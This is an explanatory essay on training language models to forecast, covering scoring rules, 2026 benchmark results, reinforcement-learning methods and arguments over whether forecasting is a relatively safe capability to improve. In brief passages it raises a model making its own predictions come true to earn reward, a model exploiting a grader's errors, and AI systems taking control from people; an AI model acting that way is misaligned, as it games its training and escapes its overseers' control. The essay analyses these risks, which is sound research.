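# Dual-use risks of training language models to forecast

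## What forecasting training is, and the claim that it is safer

Forecasting training changes a language model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text) so that the model gives more accurate probabilities for events whose outcome it does not know, such as an election, an interest-rate decision, the spread of a disease or an experiment. Companies and governments already pay human specialists for such probabilities. Some researchers think forecasting is safer to improve in a machine than most other abilities, such as writing software or doing science. Forecasting is also dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. For example, an early warning of a bank failure is as useful to a speculator as to a regulator.

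### Questions, probabilities and scores

A forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. The online platform Metaculus (2026) puts such questions to AI systems in a continuing contest called FutureEval. A typical question from its spring round asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before March 15, 2026. A probability forecast is a number, such as 20%, rather than a yes or no. After the deadline, the organisers settle the question and score everyone who answered.

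The most common score is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of two events, only one of which happens, scores

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34.

Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the confidence did more harm than good.

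The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The score it should expect is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. The forecaster therefore does best, on average, by stating its true belief, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The derivation fails if the forecast itself affects the event, because p then depends on q.

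Forecasting accuracy has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In the spring round, 33% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus turned out Yes. A program that answered 33% every time would have had excellent calibration, no discrimination, and a Brier score of about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Skilled forecasters stand out for their discrimination. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could distinguish events that would happen from those that would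 not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### Trained models and forecasting systems

A forecasting system is a language model plus the search tools, prompts and averaging steps that turn it into a forecaster. The model may have been trained to forecast, or it may be the same general model that millions of people use for everyday tasks such as email.

Metaculus's in-house bots are some of the simplest systems. Each bot searches for news, then uses a prompt of about 30 lines to get an existing model to give the status quo outcome and one scenario leading to each answer. The bot repeats the forecast five times and submits an aggregate. Commercial systems do the same things on a larger scale. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test of a system from the start-up FutureSearch on whether the rate of colds would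 halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and listed 212 sources. A human superforecaster gave 5–10% for the same question.

Most of the leading systems of 2026 seem to be mainly of this assembled kind. In a Metaculus survey of people who built bots for the spring round, the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus had all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model of the GPT-5 series in their final forecasts. Cassi was the top system in July 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi breaks a question into sub-questions, retrieves recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has one more model weigh their reasoning.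 The start-up Torchcast, however, told the institute that it combines commercial models with models it has trained itself. Many builders keep their designs private, so other systems may also contain models their builders trained.

A high place on a 2026 leaderboard is thus mostly evidence of how accurate forecasts from general models with good tools have become. It provides very little evidence about what forecasting training does to a model.

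### AI forecasters against people in 2026

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than language models. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, while GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error.

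In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. ForecastBench combines "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, with "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Across both types, the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

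The comparison is weakest on the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on statistical extrapolation since, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 predictions came from individuals who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters do better in teams that argue and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound.

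Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, which raised the possibility that it was copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they were shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 scored worse than the price and none scored better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, though the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 settled questions. The human forecasters saw the prices too, so access to them doesn't make the comparison between humans and models unfair. But when models match humans on these questions, it is largely because both start from the same good estimate and add little to it.

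Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by running people and machines on the same new questions. It compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten paid Pro Forecasters, whose answers are hidden from the bots. For a yes-or-no question the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which is about the score they would get on a single question by giving 57% to the true outcome when the Pros gave 70%. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer round, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human, but Pros filled six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

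The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest that people and bots enter together. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them. The cup is a looser test than the matches against the Pros. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions run for about four months. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competition.

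On well-defined questions that settle within months, then, the best AI systems and the best people are about level. Elsewhere the record is thinner. Astral Codex Ten, reporting conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes several remaining weaknesses:

- Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. When the institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts expected this ability to improve gradually as models get smarter, and thought that AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters.
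- Causal questions ask what difference an action would make. If a bad economy helps a party to win an election and then persists, the party's victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. No ordinary contest can settle such a question, because nobody observes the other branch. The institute is experimenting with a strategy game, Freeciv, which researchers can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed.
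- Progress in AI has repeatedly outrun the forecasts of superforecasters, human and artificial.
- Long-range questions take years or decades to settle, so nobody has yet tested AI systems on them properly. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment keeps an edge there.

These gaps matter for assessing risk because someone choosing between plans, whether for a vaccination campaign or an attack, needs to know what would follow from each option. That is a conditional or causal question, and parity on questions like "will this happen by June?" does not automatically carry over to it.

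### The claim in testable form

The claim that forecasting is a relatively safe ability to improve is too vague to test. A more precise version is that the same amount of training raises the risk of serious harm less when it improves a model's forecasting than when it improves its coding, scientific ability or agentic ability (carrying out long tasks with tools and little supervision). The intuition is that a forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a working program can do damage as soon as it runs.

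Put as an experiment, the claim concerns copies of one model. One copy gets forecasting training, another gets the same amount of training in, say, coding, and ΔR stands for the change in risk that follows. The claim is that

ΔR(forecasting) < ΔR(coding),

and likewise for science and agentic work. This is a comparison, so a single harmful use of forecasts cannot refute it: coding has harmful uses too. Nor would its truth make forecasting training safe. A developer could accept the inequality and still decide that the left-hand side was too large.

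Comparing risk after a given amount of training can mislead. If a thousand hours of computing improve coding a great deal and forecasting hardly at all, the forecasting copy may look safe only because the training did not work. A fair test must also report how much forecasting accuracy rose, and preferably compare risk at a similar level of benefit. Deciding which benefits are similar requires some judgment, since a fall in Brier score and a rise in the share of programming tasks solved have no common unit. Researchers also cannot observe risk directly, so they must measure stand-ins, such as scores on tests of hazardous knowledge or rates of deception, and argue from those to harm in the world.

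### Four routes to harm

Forecasting training could raise the risk of serious harm in four ways, and a low risk on one says little about the others.

Forecasting training could raise a model's general capability, the shared factor behind its scores on many unrelated tests. Good forecasting requires finding evidence, weighing it and doing arithmetic with uncertain quantities. If training strengthens these skills generally, the model also improves at dangerous tasks.

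Forecasting training could improve a specific dangerous skill while general capability scores stay flat. A model that learns to predict which experiments will succeed might help a weapons programme avoid the ones that would fail. Learning to predict how people respond to events might also make a model better at persuading them. Adjacent capabilities are harmful abilities like these that are thought to draw on the same skills as forecasting.

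The training could also change what the model tries to do, as distinct from what it can do. If a system is rewarded for accurate predictions and has some power over events, it could in principle earn more reward by making its predictions come true.

Finally, harmful use is harm that people do with the accurate forecasts themselves, even if the training changed nothing else about the model. Organizations that compete with others already want such forecasts. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, as quoted in the Straits Times article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic has worked for the British government.

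The side effects of forecasting training are changes in general capability, in a specific skill or in conduct, and they require a change in the model's weights. A forecasting system built around an unmodified model cannot have them, although its search tools may make it more useful for other purposes while attached. The contests of 2026 are therefore mainly evidence about harmful use. They show that forecasts close to the best human standard are now cheap. According to the Hindustan Times, an answer from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Evidence on side effects has to come from testing the same model before and after forecasting training.

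## How a language model is trained to forecast

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train a language model to forecast. A program scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. AI companies use the same method to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer within seconds. Most of the difficulties in training a model to forecast arise because nobody can check a forecast until its deadline passes, and even then one outcome is weak evidence about whether the stated probability was right.

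### The procedure

A developer needs thousands of questions whose answers the developer knows and the model does not. A model's knowledge ends at a cutoff date, when its makers stopped collecting training text. The developer can therefore train it on questions about events that happened after that date, instead of waiting for new events.

The questions come from prediction markets or from news. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) used about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, and another 100,000 generated with software from Lightning Rod Labs. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) started from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote three questions per article, each with a short answer. A typical question asks who will be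 confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one per article and rewrote any that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions.

The model also needs evidence, all of which must date from before the outcome. For each question, Turtel and colleagues picked a random moment while the market was open and gave the model only headlines dated before that day. Chandak and colleagues searched a stored archive of news instead of the live web and ignored everything from the last month before the event. Even with that restriction, adding the five most relevant passages raised the accuracy of various models by 9–18%.

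The model then answers the same question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0), each answer earns the reward

R = −(p − y)²,

which is the Brier score for a single question with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.

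Suppose the model gives an event probabilities of 40%, 60%, 70% and 80% in four answers, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, and their average is −0.1625. The program subtracts the average from each reward, then adjusts the weights to make the words of above-average answers more likely and the words of below-average answers less likely. The 80% answer gets the biggest boost (+0.1225), and the 40% answer gets a cut (−0.1975). This comparison within a group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of these projects adapt. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because it starts to memorise outcomes on a second pass.

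This procedure grades only the forecast, so the model becomes more likely to repeat any reasoning that preceded a good forecast, whether that reasoning was sound or lucky. The same reward can therefore strengthen quite different skills, which makes the side effects of the training hard to predict.

### Noisy outcomes

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, illustrates the problem of noise with a die. The right probability for a six is 1/6. When a six comes up, a forecast of 1/6 earns −0.69 and a forecast of 100% earns 0, so the training update reinforces the wrong forecast. Over many rolls the forecast of 1/6 scores better, averaging −0.14 against −0.83, but real events seldom come in long series. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States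 elects a president once every four years, in a different context each time.

Levy tested how much the noise harms training. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as the percentage chance of a Yes, and replaced it with a Yes or No drawn at random with that probability. A small model trained on the true numbers got about 75% of the problems right. One trained on the random outcomes got about 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for using the right answer format. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real questions ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy concedes that a flaw in his version of GRPO weakens these results, so they probably exaggerate the harm.

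Levy's preferred remedy was to train on the market price instead of the outcome. A price of 17% for rolling a six is a far better guide to the probability than a single roll. But Lee and colleagues note that a model trained only to match the market will struggle to beat it. They suggest relying on prices where similar questions are rare and on outcomes where they are plentiful. Danny Halawi and colleagues used an early compromise in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). According to Lee and colleagues, Halawi's team accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, they accepted anything from 60% to 75%.

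### Leaked answers

A leak is any clue to the outcome that a real forecaster could not have had. A date filter on a search engine removes only some leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. If a company shuts down in 2024, later news hardly mentions it, so questions generated from that news mostly concern companies that survived, and a model can do well by assuming survival.

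Leaked answers can harm training as well as inflate results. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer outright. When they trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for giveaways. When they removed the leaks, training improved the model's forecasting, and the remaining filters produced a better model from a third as many questions.

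The surest protection against leaked answers is to train on questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and updates the weights once the outcomes are known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains without waiting for outcomes. Its 680 questions resolve only after training has ended, and the reward comes from a second language model that grades each stretch of reasoning against a rubric. This approach gives up the main advantage of forecasting as a training task, which is that real outcomes determine the reward. A grader can make consistent errors, and the trained model may learn to exploit them.

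### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Standard GRPO can make a model severely overconfident because of one step in the algorithm. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This gives every group equal weight, which helps in mathematics but harms forecasting.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores 0 and the 90% answer −0.01. If it doesn't, they score −1 and −0.81. The 100% answer is slightly better nine times in ten and much worse the other time, so the 90% answer has the higher average score, −0.09 against −0.10. Subtracting the mean of the two scores and dividing by their standard deviation gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap. The 100% answer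 now averages +0.8 and the 90% answer −0.8, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of a model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then forecast zero. When the team removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched to Chinese or gibberish, so the team added penalties for both. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced overconfidence about other chance outcomes to the same division and found that two algorithms without it stayed well calibrated. Later projects have mostly dropped the division.

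In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting start-up Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with a logarithmic score, although both are proper scoring rules. A logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for a confident error, so one such error can outweigh the rest of a training batch.

Open-ended questions need a different reward, because the model must supply an answer as well as a probability q that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues first tried a version of the Brier score that gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability P of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = P, which gives P². For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, that is only 0.01, barely more than the zero it gets for not guessing, and the trained model answered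 "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and stating q = P is still optimal because the extra point does not depend on q. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Rewarding correctness alone produced badly calibrated models.

### Results

Halawi and colleagues trained their model by imitation, fine-tuning it on examples of a model's reasoning that had led to forecasts better than the market's. According to Levy, their system approached the accuracy of the human crowd on selected kinds of question, such as those where the crowd was very unsure.

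In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model answer each question twice and trained it to prefer the answer closer to the outcome. They also trained control models on the same material with the rankings shuffled. The DeepSeek control scored 0.212, the same as the untrained model, while the version trained on the correct rankings scored 0.197 (lower is better). The gain therefore came from the outcomes, not from extra exposure to news.

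| Project | Model | Training questions | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, ranked pairs | Phi-4 14B | 9,800 | 0.221 | 0.200 | GPT-4o: 0.196 |
| Same project | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9,800 | 0.212 | 0.197 | GPT-4o: 0.196 |
| Turtel and colleagues, reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 14B | about 10,000 | 0.214 | 0.197 | OpenAI's o1: 0.197 |
| Same project, average of seven forecasts | DeepSeek-R1 14B | about 110,000 | 0.214 | 0.193 | Polymarket prices: 0.162 |
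| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly lower |
| Levy | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 512 | −1.66 | −0.42 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: −0.62 |

The first four rows give Brier scores, where lower is better. The last two use other scores, where higher is better, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. 14B means 14 billion weights. In the journal version of their reinforcement-learning paper, Turtel and colleagues report 0.190 on a smaller set of 1,265 test questions.

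These gains are real but modest. The 14B model matched o1, a much larger system of its time, but closed only about a third of the gap between its original score and the market's. More data of the same kind added little. Increasing the training set from 10,000 questions to 110,000 changed the score for a single forecast from 0.197 to 0.195, a difference that could be due to chance.

Mantic's result matters more for current systems because it started from a stronger model. Its logarithmic score is 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score by 7 points, which means that the typical probability it gave to what actually happened (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to about 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions had resolved Yes in the previous round, would have scored 22.3, equivalent to about 58%. Mantic gave the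 model research reports prepared by other software and a tool for combining scenarios. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the score never reached the level at which the better-equipped model had started.

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8B model to forecast and tested it on 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025 (*Curating the Future*, ICML 2026). After training, it had a better Brier score than the 120B model GPT-OSS and named the right answer more often than the 235B version of Qwen3. In this study, performance kept improving with more training data.

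Levy's small models are harder to judge because his score measures agreement with Polymarket prices, not with actual outcomes, and his comparison gave each model only a short news summary. When he supplied longer summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the trained models did.

### What a better score consists of

A lower Brier score can come from better calibration, better discrimination or both. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to half of all questions and 10% to the other half. Events in the 90% group happen 70% of the time, and those in the 10% group happen 30% of the time. The Brier score is 0.25, the same as for saying 50% throughout. If the forecaster says 70% and 30% instead, the score drops to 0.21. This improvement comes entirely from calibration, because the forecaster still sorts the questions into the same two groups and knows nothing new about any of them.

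A formula that Allan Murphy published in a meteorology journal in 1973 separates the parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let w be a group's share of all forecasts, f its stated probability, o the frequency with which its events happened, and ō the frequency over all questions. Then

Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination: it grows as the groups' frequencies move apart, and it lowers the score. The last depends only on the questions. (If a group mixes forecasts of different sizes, small correction terms appear.)

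| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Question term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% and 10%; events happen 70% and 30% of the time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 70% and 30%; same events | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sorts the questions better: says 80% and 20%, and is right to | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Moving from the first row to the second should carry less risk than moving from the second to the third. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could make the first move without changing the model, by using a lookup table that turns 90% into 70%. The model would still rank ten planned attacks in the same order of likely success. To rank them better, it has to find better evidence or reason better about causes, and those skills have many uses besides forecasting. For example, a model that has learned to find obscure facts can also find them for a weapons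 designer.

Better calibration can also aid harm, because people who know that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time can better decide when to act and how much to stake. But this helps them use forecasts harmfully more than it gives the model a new ability. Some gains in discrimination may not involve deeper reasoning, since a model may just learn that questions about dramatic events usually resolve No and questions about routine ones usually resolve Yes. The claim that gains in discrimination are riskier than gains in calibration is an argument that the training papers did not test.

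### Which part the training improves

The training papers only partly separate calibration from discrimination. In their reinforcement-learning paper, Turtel and colleagues report a calibration error alongside the Brier score, but no measure of discrimination. Their figures still allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from calibration. The untrained model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.118 on average. The average of the squared differences is at least the square of that number, or about 0.014, so correcting the probabilities without any training could have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.014. Training and averaging together lowered it by 0.021. Since the trained model's average calibration error was only 0.042, most of the improvement was probably in calibration. A correction fitted to other questions would lower the score by a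 little less than this estimate implies.

Levy's results point the same way. On his scale, answering 50% to every question scores −0.69. The smallest model started at −1.66, so more than three quarters of its gain could have come just from no longer making confident errors. The results in the earlier paper by Turtel and colleagues are ambiguous. Training raised the share of very accurate forecasts from 23% to 33% and the share of very bad ones from 7.5% to 8.5%. Better discrimination would produce more very accurate forecasts, but so would moving cautious forecasts closer to 0% or 100%.

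The best evidence of a gain beyond calibration comes from Chandak and colleagues, who write that their improvements are "not merely from calibration". The answers to their questions are names or places. Changing the probability a model states for its answer doesn't change the answer, so when the model gives the right one more often, something other than calibration must have improved, though it is unclear what. The model may reason better from the passages it reads, recall relevant facts more readily, or have learned what kinds of answers news stories tend to have.

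Mantic reports a single combined score. The gain was larger with research reports, which suggests that its model learned to use evidence better, but the model received the reports and the scenario tool together, and nobody has tested the two separately. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which a correction applied after training beat forecasting-specific fine-tuning, and calls for a direct comparison of the two with the same model, data and compute. If the correction did as well, most of the benefit of forecasting training would be available without changing the weights, and so without the side effects of changing them.

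Two papers use better measures. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) splits the Brier score into its parts for several models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, but it compares different models rather than one model before and after training. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) measures how much more probability a forecast assigned to the actual outcome than the market did at the time. It hides the market price from the model, which guards against the price-copying suspected on ForecastBench, but a better-calibrated model can still score higher without having more knowledge.

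What a model learns also depends on whether it searches for evidence itself. In the projects of Turtel, Chandak and Mantic, separate software gathered the evidence and the model only read it, so training could teach the model to weigh evidence but not to look for it. None of these projects trained on causal questions either. Search is starting to become part of training. In *FutureWorld*, the model gathers evidence for open questions itself, and Mantic lists the same change among its next steps. Such training would reward skill at finding information, which has many more uses than a well-calibrated probability.

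## The arguments for and against, and the harms most often named

So far, the claim that forecasting is relatively safe to improve rests more on argument than on measurement. Most of the people who argue for it want better AI forecasts, though they also raise several of the best objections.

### Understanding the world and building things

Lukas Finnveden sets out the central distinction in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group concerned with how society should prepare for very capable AI. He separates understanding and predicting the world from building new technologies. His main examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. His examples of building are coding, AI research, biological research and making robots.

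He worries that new technologies will cause accidents, mainly AI systems taking control from people, or that people will misuse them, mainly to make biological weapons. Better understanding could reduce both risks. He therefore suspects, but "is not confident", that it is good for AI to be better at understanding relative to building.

This is useful advice only if a developer can improve one without the other. Finnveden gives four reasons to think so:

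- Building usually has better feedback. An engineer soon finds out whether a device works.
- Precise mathematical models are usually easier to make in building, and more helpful.
- Technology is more specialised and modular, while understanding has to combine messy evidence from many fields.
- Understanding is more political, so people working on it more often have to correct for bias.

Finnveden grants that all four have exceptions, and forecasting is an awkward case for the first. Developers can train models to forecast because they can turn the news into thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody can do for philosophy. A model that learns from Brier scores therefore gains understanding the way people usually build things, by trying many options and keeping what works. Finnveden's contrast between understanding and building fits better for questions that take decades to settle,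 or that ask what a policy would cause. Those questions are harder to train on because the feedback comes too late or never.

A broader objection is that no clear line separates forecasting technology from better general reasoning. Many of the advances that improved AI forecasts were ordinary improvements to language models. Finnveden expects this to continue, and advises people who want better forecasts not to work on making AI agents better in general, since companies will do that anyway. These advances show that general ability improves forecasting. It doesn't follow that training a model to forecast improves its general ability, which is what the risk depends on, and only experiments on trained models can settle whether it does.

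The distinction is weakest when people use a forecast to decide what to build. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and can't tell which. One experiment in ten succeeds. If a forecasting model picks out 8 of the 10 good ideas and wrongly picks 18 of the 90 bad ones, and the laboratory tests only those 26, nearly one experiment in three succeeds. The model triples the success rate without building anything, whether the laboratory is developing a vaccine or a pathogen.

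Lee and colleagues present this use as a benefit. They suggest that an automated scientist could accelerate discovery by repeatedly estimating an experiment's chance of success before committing resources, then learning from the results. Someone who shares Finnveden's fear of new technologies should find that prospect worrying.

How worrying this is depends on how slow or expensive experiments are. When a test takes seconds, as it often does in software, a programmer can just run it. Forecasts save much more when each test requires a large training run or weeks of laboratory work, as in much of AI research and biology, the two fields that worry Finnveden most. A forecaster of this kind only chooses among ideas, though, so somebody still has to come up with them and carry out the work.

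The effect also depends on which part of forecasting improves. Choosing experiments requires ranking them, which depends on discrimination, while deciding whether a risk is too high to accept depends much more on the level of the probability, and therefore on calibration. Much of the training so far seems to have mainly improved calibration, which would fit Finnveden's hopes better than mainly improving discrimination.

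### Advancing the protective abilities first

Differential development means advancing protective abilities faster than dangerous ones. A note by Forethought applies the idea to proposals for an international AI project. Such proposals usually give the project control of all the largest training runs. The note proposes that the project control only those that also aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Governments would encourage helpful abilities through grants, prizes and advance promises to buy. Forecasting and strategic foresight come first on the note's list of helpful abilities, because they would help decision-makers anticipate what is coming, including what AI itself will soon be able to do.

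Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt also recommend building AI forecasting systems, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They add that one organisation can often speed up a beneficial application by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require general agreement.

Under this approach, forecasting training could make dangerous abilities arrive sooner and still be worthwhile. For example, good AI forecasts might otherwise arrive 12 months before AI that can automate AI research. If a training programme brings the forecasts forward by six months and the automation forward by two, the period in which people can use the forecasts to prepare grows to 16 months. If it brings the automation forward by eight months instead, the period shrinks to 10. Nobody has good estimates of how far training would bring either one forward. The case for differential development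 therefore depends on how much forecasting training speeds up other abilities, which the claim of relative safety also leaves open.

The Forethought note, which its author calls work in progress, raises a serious objection to its own plan. Other people might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. This would be a particular problem for forecasting, because a developer who wants the best forecasts starts with the most capable general model available. A permit to train a forecaster above the computing threshold would in practice let the developer train a powerful general model and then add some forecasting training. That general model could be dangerous even if the forecasting training were harmless. The note argues in response that the benefits of helpful abilities could justify a small increase in the risk from dangerous ones.

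This problem goes away if developers apply forecasting training only to models that already exist, as the published projects did.

### Catastrophes as mistakes

The most ambitious argument for better forecasts is that they could help prevent catastrophes that almost nobody wants. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of human extinction, and of AI systems taking control, comes from such "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want either outcome, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance of an AI takeover. His own estimate of that chance would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's judgment, but the reasoning is plausible, because people who foresee a disaster they don't want have a strong reason to avoid it.

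The argument covers only harms that no powerful group wants. Better forecasts would help a government that wants to crush its opposition see which protests will spread and which arrests will backfire, so it would make fewer mistakes. Finnveden suspects that the large majority who oppose extinction could restrain the few who don't, but there is no such majority against every act of repression or every war. Forecasting could therefore lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of repression and war.

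People may also ignore the forecasts. An Astral Codex Ten post points out that governments already keep policies that no honest expert supports, and questions why one more expert would change that. The post's author discounted AI forecasts himself. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into achieving such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters aren't reliable on this kind of question, and remained hopeful. He may well be right, but anyone could dismiss an unwelcome forecast for the same reason.

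The experience with human forecasters is discouraging too. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a LessWrong forum post by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that charitable funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author can't find decisions that demonstrably improved as a result. One commenter replies that forecasts should become more useful as very advanced AI approaches, because there will be more trends to extrapolate and AI labour to do the work. Finnveden argues that human forecasting spread slowly because professions change slowly, whereas AI developers already measure everything numerically, and that AI will eventually outperform the experts it competes with. These replies explain the poor record and predict improvement, but they don't show that forecasting has led to better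 decisions so far.

Forecasts would do little harm or good if nobody acted on them, but uptake will probably be uneven. A trader who ignores a good forecast loses money within weeks, whereas a minister may never learn that ignoring one was a mistake. Hedge funds are already the quickest buyers. Organisations with a simple goal and fast feedback will probably use accurate forecasts before the institutions that are supposed to prevent catastrophes do. That order of uptake weakens the argument from mistakes more than a general doubt about forecasting does.

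Another difficulty is that forecasting training helps least with rare events, long periods and the effects of policies, which are central to the decisions that could prevent a catastrophe. Finnveden accepts that there are almost no outcomes to train on for questions more than a year ahead. He proposes using questions that settle within 1–12 months to learn which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts, then applying the lessons to longer-term questions. He also suggests training a model only on old text, so that it could practise forecasting later decades whose outcomes researchers already know. Both ideas are sensible, but it isn't clear that what works for next spring's election would also work for an unprecedented technology.

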